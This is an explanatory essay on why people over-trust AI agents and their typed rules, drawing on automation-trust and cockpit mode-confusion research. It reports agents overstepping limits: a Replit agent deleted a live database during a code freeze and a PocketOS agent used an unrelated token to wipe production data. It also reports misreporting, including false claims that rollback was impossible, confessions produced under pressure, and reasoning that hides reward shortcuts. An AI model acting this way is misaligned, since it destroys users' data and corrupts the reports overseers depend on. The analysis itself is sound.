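Both 9.5% and 63% are correct for the same 30 runs. The lower figure applies if the next job is drawn from the same mix of work, and the higher one applies if the job tempts the agent. A developer who moves the agent from changing the shop's colours to working on its live checkout needs the higher figure, but has usually formed an impression of the agent from all 30 runs.

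The true violation rate may be far below the upper bound, so the bound is not a best guess. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would expect a violation in about 3% of further tests after 30 tests without one, and in 20% after three such tests. Published tests of the same agent might justify assuming from the start that lower rates are more likely.

The evidence is often weaker than the table suggests. Runs on the same toy inbox resemble one another, and Zhang and colleagues found that an agent's good and bad runs cluster by task, so 30 repetitions of one task may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests. Developers also rarely know *n*, because the agent's history shows how many jobs it has finished but not in how many it came close to breaking the rule. For Yue's agent after compaction, *n* may have been zero, in which case her clean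 record put no limit on the violation rate.

### How reliability reduces checking

Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in aircraft and factories long before language models existed. In their influential paper *Trust in Automation* (2004), the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People rely on a system where it will fail if they trust it too much, and give up help they could have used if they trust it too little.

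Lee and See also distinguish between trusting a whole system and trusting one of its functions. A developer who has watched an agent write good code for a month has reason to trust its code. If that trust extends to the whole agent, it includes trust that the agent will follow rules, which the month's work may have barely tested.

On their account, trust can be based on a system's past performance, an understanding of how it works or knowledge of what its designers intended. Yue's trust was based on past performance. Understanding compaction would have given her a reason to expect different behaviour in a much larger inbox, and she cited compaction soon afterwards to explain the failure. She probably knew about it beforehand but did not think of it at the time.

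Trust affects how closely people watch. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several tasks in a simple flight simulation, including catching any engine faults that an automated system missed. Participants caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They monitored well when it was their only task. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same lapse in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not prevent it.

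People usually delegate work to an agent so they can do something else, and the participants monitored badly in that situation. The participants in Anthropic's test of auto mode also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, though fatigue could explain that as easily as growing trust.

The psychologist Neville Moray argued that a person with several duties should look less often at a source that seldom fails, and is complacent only if they look less often than they should. By that standard, a developer can reasonably stop checking whether an agent follows a rule about indentation, but not a rule about the production database, especially if the runs behind the developer's confidence never tested the database rule. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant quoted in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), says that in her experience most people either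 over-trust agents or "micromanage every output".

### How users absorb failures

People can adjust to failures without much changing the belief that runs without a violation have built up, even though a failure should correct it. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, studied how people keep using language models that have repeatedly failed them. Between May and September 2025, the lead author held hour-long video interviews with 36 graduate students at one American research university. All but one used language models, and 15 were not native English speakers. Two researchers coded a sample of the transcripts and settled disagreements by discussion, and then the whole team looked for wider patterns.

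The researchers describe a three-stage cycle. A failure makes the user aware of a risk, the user acts to reduce it, and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains. The next failure starts the cycle again. Nearly all the students (35) had seen a model invent information. Most rephrased their prompts (32) or checked answers elsewhere (31), and 33 justified continuing to use the model by limiting it to tasks where errors mattered less.

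One student, P20, asked a model for a recipe that used only the ingredients in the kitchen. The model suggested other ingredients three times in a row. P20 then wrote more specific prompts and eventually felt they had "got the hang of it". P20 saw the failures as a problem with the wording and did not conclude that a model can break even a well-worded limit. If the next prompt works, the new wording seems to be the reason, although the model might have complied with the old wording on another attempt.

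Users can also switch between seeing the model as a tool and seeing it as something like a person, as 20 students did. P20 called it "just a mathematical framework" that nobody should trust, but also thanked it and felt obliged to be kind to it. Viana and colleagues argue that this switching makes the model's flaws easier to tolerate. They also suggest that people who see a model as a person forgive its errors more readily, as they would a colleague's, and that its flattering replies increase their trust. This is a proposal, not a finding, and they acknowledge that interviews are poorly suited to measuring such effects.

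Some failures never start the cycle because the user does not see them. Another student, P33, accepted code from a model and considered it a success. The code drew a convincing graph, and P33 did not discover that the model had written a function to generate the expected result until the graph failed to change with new data.

The study also found that trust did not always grow: 25 students had lost trust in models, and 22 had stopped using them for particular tasks. Many kept using them because of deadlines, competition or the demands of writing in a second language. A developer who keeps writing rules after a violation may likewise have little faith in them. But the students mostly used chatbots and could check an answer before acting on it. Someone who gives an agent access to an inbox may not be able to check its actions before it takes them.

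### When an agent repeats the rule

Some users check whether a rule is still in force by asking the agent to repeat it. Like a run without a violation, a correct answer is reassuring but is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured how often models restate a requirement correctly while departing from it.

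Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints. In the main condition, the user pressed for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints. The brief was still in the context window, so this did not test whether the model would lose the constraints over time.

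The models restated the constraints almost perfectly. All 1,423 final restatements that did not hit a length limit met the required accuracy of 80%. Yet many of the proposals stretched or broke at least one constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured runs with both a correct restatement and a stretched or broken constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

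Oerther, Oerther and Gadhamshetty later simplified this result in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Intern*, which cites it under an earlier title as showing that a model "frequently restates a constraint it is simultaneously violating". But Claude Opus 4.6 rated 91.1% of the non-compliant runs as stretching a constraint without breaking it outright. Human raters were stricter. Among the runs they examined, they found outright violations in 36.6% of those under pressure and 7.7% of those with a single request. The models' correct restatements are well established, but the measured frequency of outright violations depends on who judges them.

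A model's restatement of a rule helps predict compliance only if models that comply are more likely to restate the rule correctly. In Kruthof's test, practically every model gave a correct restatement in every run, so restatements could not distinguish compliant runs from noncompliant ones. The models' own checklists were no better. Of 229 departures that appeared in a final checklist, the models marked 223 as compliant and flagged none as a problem.

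Kruthof's proposals were only text, and he does not claim the finding extends to code, where a small pilot gave mixed results. Prohibitions held up best of the eight types of constraint. Models failed to satisfy 2.5% of them, compared with 19.8% of resource limits. That is mildly encouraging for a rule such as "never touch production", although a language model sorted the constraints into types.

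An agent's failure to repeat a rule is more useful evidence than its success, because failure suggests that the rule may no longer be available to the model. Oerther and colleagues recommend asking a model to return code fragments hidden in its instruction file and to paraphrase its most important rules, and restarting the session if it can do neither. They note that passing this check "establishes nothing about subsequent adherence".

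The wording of the question also matters, because a question that states the rule puts it back into the context window. An agent asked "Do you remember not to touch production?" can answer correctly even if compaction had removed the rule. Asking "What have I told you not to do?" can reveal that the rule is missing.

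## What research on mode confusion explains

A developer who believes a rule is still in effect after the agent has lost it is wrong about the machine's state. Aviation researchers have studied this kind of mistake for more than thirty years, because an airliner's autopilot has many states and a crew that confuses two of them can crash. Pilots don't instruct an autopilot in English, but they have entered instructions and wrongly assumed that the aircraft would follow them.

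### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a state of a machine that changes what its controls do. When Caps Lock is on, for example, the letter keys produce capitals, so a password typed as usual fails. Donald Norman called this kind of mistake a mode error, in which a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

Norman's idea came from simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that it needs extending for modern cockpits. An autopilot can also change mode because the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or because the pilot's settings would make it fly unsafely. The pilot therefore has to keep track of changes that nobody in the cockpit asked for, an ability Sarter and Woods call mode awareness. A pilot who loses it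 may experience what Sarter and Woods call an automation surprise, when the aircraft does something unexpected.

Sarter and Woods give a crash at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which is normally harmless. But the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, and in that phase the same action also started a mode called OPEN DESCENT. In this mode the engines went to idle and the autopilot did not apply the altitude limits already programmed. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to check for a change of mode.

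### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots understood such systems by having 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the type in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers built events into the hour-long flight that were meant to expose gaps in a pilot's knowledge, and asked questions when the pilot wasn't busy.

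Most of the pilots managed routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did much worse when something unusual happened. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers towards takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the throttle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Three of those 16 understood the system and saw their mistake when the researchers asked about disconnecting it. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert, because a person can recite it but doesn't apply it when it matters. A developer who can explain compaction but still relies on an instruction typed that morning has the same problem.

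Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and two indicators vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to announce a fault.

In the finding most similar to typing a rule for an AI agent, pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, but didn't activate a mode that would make the aircraft fly to it. Five of the six trainees did this, nine times in total, and two of the experienced pilots did it once each. They were surprised when the aircraft didn't respond. Sarter and Woods compare their behaviour to talking to a colleague. A human crew member who hears a new altitude understands that they should fly to it and works out how, but the flight computer stored the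 number and no active mode used it.

If a pilot entered a value but forgot to activate the mode that used it, the computer could still use the value once the mode was on. Many harnesses have no mode that would turn a developer's typed instruction, such as "never touch production", into a limit.

The experiment has limits as evidence about flying. The pilots were volunteers, all on one type of aircraft, and they only described how they would abandon a takeoff. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked. The researchers also chose events that would cause trouble, so the results don't show how often pilots make these mistakes on ordinary flights. But one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the results do show that experienced professionals can have gaps in their knowledge without realising it.

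### The accident near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

The A320's autopilot panel used one knob and one small window for two ways of setting a descent. The pilot could choose either an angle in degrees or a vertical speed, which the window displayed in hundreds of feet per minute, and a button switched between the two modes. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a page from the US Federal Aviation Administration, "-3.3" in the window meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

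The captain had told his co-pilot that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at their speed meant losing about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the ground about 45 seconds later. The panel did show the active mode, close to the digits.

Writers often present the accident as a proven case of mode confusion, but the investigators were more careful. The French Commission of Investigation (1993) concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" using vertical speed during the descent. It could not settle how the aircraft came to be descending so fast. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) says that nobody could establish the reason "with any degree of certainty". It considers two kinds of explanation:

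- The crew made a mistake. They may have forgotten to change the mode, tried to change it and failed, or entered the wrong value. The Commission calls these explanations "quite probable".
- The control panel malfunctioned, either in the button that changes the mode or in the value it passed to the autopilot. The Commission calls this "very improbable".

In the part of its report titled *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation says that confusion between the two modes "appeared probable". The FAA page calls the same error "highly probable", which is a stronger claim.

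On any of these explanations, the confusing window could lead to the crash only because the crew also missed a descent four times too steep. The Commission of Investigation lists reasons they missed it. They had changed their approach late and suddenly had a lot to do, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They had also hardly spoken to each other and had skipped many of the required checks. The aircraft had no system to warn them that the ground was close.

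After the accident, the display was changed to show a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300" instead of "-33". The Commission of Investigation also wanted the chosen value to appear on the pilots' main flight display. It criticised new aircraft in general for showing modes as small groups of letters and digits, because a crew that only glanced at them could form "a wrong mental picture of the state of the automatic devices".

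### Comparing a machine with the user's picture of it

Engineers can look for such confusions before anyone flies the aircraft. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) treats both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines. A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it between them. A turnstile, for instance, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person walking through locks it again.

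Rushby's method has four steps:

1. Describe the machine as a state machine, leaving out any detail that doesn't affect its modes.
2. Describe a mental model that an operator could plausibly have, for example one suggested by the training manual.
3. Write down the condition under which the two agree.
4. Have a program run both through every possible sequence of events, and report any sequence after which they disagree.

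Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, also compare a machine with its user's model of it.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that would stop the climb at 5,000 feet while it was armed. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with altitude capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

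To analyse this, Rushby needed only two variables for the autopilot. One, *p*, is the mode that controls the climb, and the other, *a*, records whether the capture function is armed. The pilot's mental model has a single variable, *u*, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the chosen altitude. The machine and the mental model agree as long as

*u* = (*a* or *p* = levelling off)

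The table follows both through the events in the simulator.

| Event | Climb mode (*p*) | Capture armed (*a*) | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms the capture function | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot adjusts the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

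In the third row, the pilot's model is too simple but gives the right answer until the last event. A crew could fly for years without adjusting the speed at that moment. The only sign of danger was an abbreviation that disappeared from a small window. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the function had armed and then disarmed itself.

Rushby accepts that nobody can directly observe a pilot's mental model and write it down as a state machine, but he argues that a plausible model is enough to find designs that make mistakes more likely. He also says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot. The method can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen. Its advantage is that it can check many more of the possible sequences than tests with human pilots, which can cover only a small fraction.

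### A code freeze as a state machine

Software teams sometimes declare a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, often just before a release. The term suggests a system state, which a company can create by locking the repository, but a freeze can also be just an agreement among colleagues.

Suppose the online shop's developer types "Code freeze. Change nothing until I say so." One variable, *f*, is enough to describe the developer's picture. It becomes true when the developer declares the freeze and false when the developer lifts it. While *f* is true, the developer believes that changes are impossible. One variable, *w*, is also enough to describe the harness. It is true when the harness's permissions let the agent write to files and databases. The picture and the harness agree if *w* is false whenever *f* is true. The table below also shows whether the instruction is in the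 model's context window.

| Event | Harness permits writes (*w*) | Freeze in the context window | Developer believes writes are impossible (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | No |
| The developer types the freeze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compaction drops the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent requests a write | Yes, so it runs | No | Yes |

In the cockpit, it took three events and unlucky timing to make the pilot's understanding of the machine wrong, whereas the developer's is wrong after the first event. Typing another sentence doesn't help, because in this harness only a change to the permissions can change *w*. A harness like Claude Code in auto mode is more complicated, because a second model may read the developer's message and block the write.

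The developer may instead think of the freeze as an order, and expect only that the agent won't write. They may also expect the agent to keep the freeze in its context until they lift it. This is true in the second row but false in the third, where compaction has removed the sentence. Even in the second row, the model might produce a write. A diagram that records only what is possible can't show how likely this is, because that would require a probability for each step.

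The developer can withdraw the agent's permission to write, or the vendor can add a planning mode in which the harness refuses every write. Either repair would make *w* false and make the machine match the developer's picture of it. But a planning mode also allows the mistake that Sarter and Woods saw in the simulator, which was entering a target without activating anything. A developer could make the same mistake by typing "code freeze" and forgetting to switch the mode on.

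### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent and posting about the experience. Fortune reported on 23 July that the agent had wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although a "code and action freeze" was supposed to be in effect. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

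When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation. He then asked whether he could recover the data. Many platforms can roll a database back to an earlier state, but the agent told him that this wouldn't work. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's answer if he had known more about how often such systems make false statements.

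Some accounts still misreport how the case ended. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss". The OECD labels that text as AI-generated, and it conflicts with both Fortune and Vanlightly. The public account of the case comes largely from Lemkin's posts, just as the account of Summer Yue's inbox comes from hers.

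Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". According to Fortune, the company responded with three measures:

- It began separating development databases from production databases automatically. An agent at work on a new feature would then have no access to the live data.
- It improved its rollback system.
- It started developing a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without putting their code at risk. Masad wrote that the company had heard the "code freeze" complaints and was "actively working" on it.

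The third measure is the most informative about the freeze. If Replit was still building a mode in which the agent could not change code, Lemkin's freeze was probably not such a mode and seems to have existed only in what he had written to the agent. That would put him in the second or third row of the freeze table. Nobody has published the agent's full context, so it is unclear whether it still contained his instruction when the agent issued the command.

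Reactions to the case show how easily people describe a typed instruction to freeze changes as something more. Fortune wrote that the system was "in" a freeze and called it a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production, which is how people describe a setting. Lemkin treated the same freeze as a command to a subordinate when he asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". These phrases don't prove what either writer believed, since people often say a project is in a freeze when they mean only that everyone has agreed to stop. Masad didn't defend the freeze as a working limit, and two of his three remedies change what the software permits.

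### How well the comparison fits

Cockpit research is most useful for explaining confusion about things the user can't see. The crew in Rushby's example couldn't clearly see whether the capture function was armed, and a developer usually can't see at all which sentences are in the model's context. The developer may still be able to scroll up and read the freeze instruction on the screen after compaction has removed it from the model's input.

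Both systems can also change state without a request from the user, and the sign of a change may be something missing. The pilots in the simulator were slow to notice that two indicators had disappeared from a display they were watching. When a compaction summary drops a rule, the developer has even less to notice, because the summary doesn't list what it leaves out.

Pilots who are unsure of the mode can read the panel, which normally shows the autopilot's actual state. A developer who asks the agent instead gets text from a model, which may be false, like the answer Lemkin got about the rollback. Vanlightly describes another case from the same month, in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and lost the files one by one. When asked to reverse the operation,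 it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. The user's understanding of what was on the disk and the agent's record of it were both wrong.

The comparison is weaker in three respects. First, Rushby could complete his table because an autopilot always responds the same way to a given event in a given state. If a crew repeats the captain's actions with the same timing, the aircraft will climb through its altitude again. An agent may obey a freeze on one run and break it on the next even though nothing has changed, so a developer can't rely on reproducing a failure.

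Second, pilots have training, and experience seems to have protected them from at least one mistake. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot to activate a mode, compared with five of the six trainees. Pilots can learn from this mistake because they will usually see that the aircraft isn't doing what it should. A developer who types a freeze usually sees the agent stop making changes, which suggests that typing it was enough. Training also has limits, as the answers about the abandoned takeoff show.

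The last and most basic difference is that a code freeze typed to an agent may correspond to no mode at all. The Strasbourg crew probably mistook one real mode for another, and both were in the aircraft's manual. Airbus could fix an ambiguous display window by adding two zeros, but a vendor can't put a clearer label on a state its product doesn't have. The vendor would have to build the mode first, or have the harness reply to a typed freeze with a notice that writes are still allowed.

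Agents do have some real modes, and the older theory applies to these unchanged. In Claude Code, for instance, "don't push" has one effect in auto mode and another in `bypassPermissions` mode, which is the condition Norman described. A developer who has forgotten which mode is on can make a classic mode error.

Recent research on AI agents has begun to draw on this older work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a classification of reported incidents, cite mode error and automation surprise as conditions under which an agent's failures go unnoticed. But they point out that researchers developed these ideas for trained operators of machines with fixed functions, not for ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. They add that a pilot can look at a display again, but looking again doesn't undo an action that an agent has already taken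 on someone's files or accounts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify the Replit case as insufficient control because the agent didn't follow a constraint. This describes what the agent did, but not whether Lemkin thought his freeze had made writing impossible. Mode research can explain why someone might think so. To find out whether users do think this, researchers would have to ask them before anything goes wrong, as Sarter and Woods asked their pilots about the throttle before takeoff.

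## What an agent's apology or confession shows

When an agent breaks a rule, users often ask it why, as Summer Yue did after losing her emails and Jason Lemkin did after losing his database. The reply tends to read like an employee's admission of guilt, so a user can easily take it as proof that the rule was in force and that the agent chose to ignore it. In April 2026 the founder of a small software company published such a reply as evidence against his suppliers.

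### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder told the story on X the day after it happened. According to Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane describes four steps:

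1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
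4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`. The volume held the production database and its backups, and all of it was gone within nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could then find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but his customers, the rental businesses, had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

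Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. Its reply began with what seems to be one of its instructions, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued, "that's exactly what I did." It quoted another rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, and said deleting a database volume was far worse. It then wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and listed four failings, such as guessing instead of verifying.

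Crane treated the reply as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". He concluded that two safeguards, Cursor's built-in rules and his company's project rules, had failed at once. He also described the agent as "configured with explicit safety rules", which is how people talk about settings. But near the end of the same post, he wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limit. At least by the next day, Crane could explain the difference between a stated rule and an enforced one, but he still counted his written rules as safeguards.

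Most of the post criticises the two vendors. Crane quoted Cursor's claims about guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and listed earlier failures. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. He judged Railway more harshly. Its interface deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation, its tokens gave access to everything, and it kept backups in the volume they were meant to protect. After more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

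### What others have confirmed

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and adds that the site had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account, which supports much of Crane's story but contradicts part of it.

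| Claim | Evidence beyond Crane's post |
|---|---|
| One `volumeDelete` request deleted the production volume | Railway confirms it |
| Such requests took effect at once, with no way to undo them | Railway confirms it; its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action |
| The token gave access to everything in the account | Railway confirms it |
| Railway offered no narrower tokens | Railway disputes it, but concedes that its token page did not make the choice obvious |
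| The recent backups were gone | Railway had other copies off site; the deletion made the backups look unavailable |
| The agent found the token on the user's computer | Railway repeats it |
| The task, the credential mismatch and the unrelated file | None |
| The rules the agent had received, and the wording of its reply | None; Crane quotes the reply but not the full session |

Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) is evidence for the second row. In it, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the request deletes data immediately and permanently.

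According to a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Crane later wrote that the agent had been in Cursor's plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. His first post didn't mention this. If it is true, a product mode failed as well as a written instruction. Some commenters didn't believe him, while others said they had seen agents edit files in such modes.

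### The dispute over Crane's part

Many readers blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) used their verdict as a headline, *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Critics on Hacker News complained that PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, hadn't found out what the token could do, and kept no recent backup with another company. Several objected that Crane admitted no mistake. Crane replied in the thread that his company had followed all of Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used provider. One commenter defended him, arguing that Cursor had advertised safeguards and that a customer could fairly expect these to be more than text.

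Commenters also argued about the remedy. Crane had complained that Railway never made the agent type "DELETE" to confirm. One reader replied that an agent in that state would have confirmed, and another that an agent would work through any extra steps automatically. Crane's demands meet this objection because they include a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway instead now delays deletions made through its API, so they can be undone for 48 hours, whatever the agent replies to a prompt.

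Some critics said that staging and production had shared one volume. The only hint of this in Crane's post is a line in the agent's reply where it admits it didn't check whether the volume was shared. People who thought Crane naive for believing the confession could end up relying on it too.

### How a model produces a confession

Crane's angry question went into a context window that probably already held the rules, the task, the error message, the deletion request and its result. The model then produced a likely continuation, as it does at every step. When a rule has been broken and a user demands an explanation, a likely continuation quotes the rule, admits the breach and gives a plausible motive.

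Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the git rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. In its reply, the model linked the two by comparing the deletion with a force push, which overwrites shared history. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the model may have made the connection only after Crane asked. A model that never links an action to a rule beforehand can still do so afterwards, when the damage is known and the question points to it.

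A second case is a rare example of the user's tone affecting the agent's account. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes. He had set no rule about deleting files. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, Baude came back from lunch to a report that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes "by accident", that it had not restored them, and that it had found one wrong page reference. Baude typed "WTF". The agent answered, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

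The first message described what had happened to the files, which Baude could check. The second added a cause, carelessness. Only Baude's "WTF" is reported between the two, so it is hard to see what new information supported that explanation. The Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo notes that the reason for the deletion is still unknown. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

Models can also confess to errors they haven't made. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers with messages such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. That model is long out of date, so the rate can't be applied to current ones, but the result shows that a challenge alone can produce an admission.

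### What the log and the reply can establish

The statements in a confession differ in how far anyone can check them. The table sorts those from the PocketOS reply.

| Statement in the reply | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The agent ran a destructive command that nobody had asked for | The session log and Railway's records |
| It did not read Railway's documentation first | The session log, which would list the pages it opened |
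| The deletion went against its rules | A comparison of the rules with the command |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect staging only | Any reasoning it wrote before the command, though this may be incomplete |
| It deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch | The same reasoning, and repeated runs without the mismatch |

A log can establish what the agent did, and the reply shows that the model can match the action to a rule once somebody asks. Neither establishes what caused the deletion, or whether the rule influenced the agent when it sent the request.

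The model drew the deletion *y* from *p*(*y* | *c*), where *c* was its context at that moment. It later drew the reply *r* from *p*(*r* | *c*, *y*, *q*), where *q* was Crane's question. To find out whether the rule affected the deletion, someone would have to remove the rule from *c* and see how the probability of *y* changed, which can't be learned from a single reply.

Repeated runs can test an agent's explanation of its own behavior. A commenter on Hacker News proposed putting an agent in a fake environment until it does something harmful, asking it why, correcting whatever cause it names and running the test again. If the harmful action becomes rarer, the explanation was useful. Chen's experiments on compaction similarly compared violation rates with and without a policy in the summary. Crane's post describes no such test, so it is unclear whether his rules made the deletion less likely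 without preventing it this time, or had no effect.

### How well people explain themselves

People also explain their own behavior unreliably. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

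Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases work out what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than remembering the cause. They cited experiments in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. The participants' explanations therefore need not contain any inside knowledge.

The same check would work on an agent's confession. Someone could give a different model the PocketOS rules, the log and Crane's question, and ask it to answer as if it had deleted the volume. If its reply were just as fluent and specific, the original would look much less like a first-hand account.

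In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that the reliability of people's reports of their own thinking depends on how and when researchers collect them. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to fairly well, while people who explain themselves later have to infer more. By that argument, the reasoning an agent wrote before a deletion should be better evidence of why it acted than the explanation it gives afterwards.

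### How well models explain themselves

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with worked examples. In one condition, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments about the question's subject. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

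Newer models write long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others at Anthropic slipped hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a shortcut earned a high score for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

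The experiments show that a model's reasoning can leave out something that changed the outcome. A hint in an exam question is very different from a rule in an instructions file, and a model may be more likely to write about an explicit prohibition. Still, if an agent's reasoning before a deletion doesn't mention a rule, a reader can't conclude that the rule had no influence. Nor does a mention show that the agent applied the rule correctly. In the supermarket test by Bandara and colleagues, the two agents that decided wrongly had retrieved the right rules and written about the conflict.

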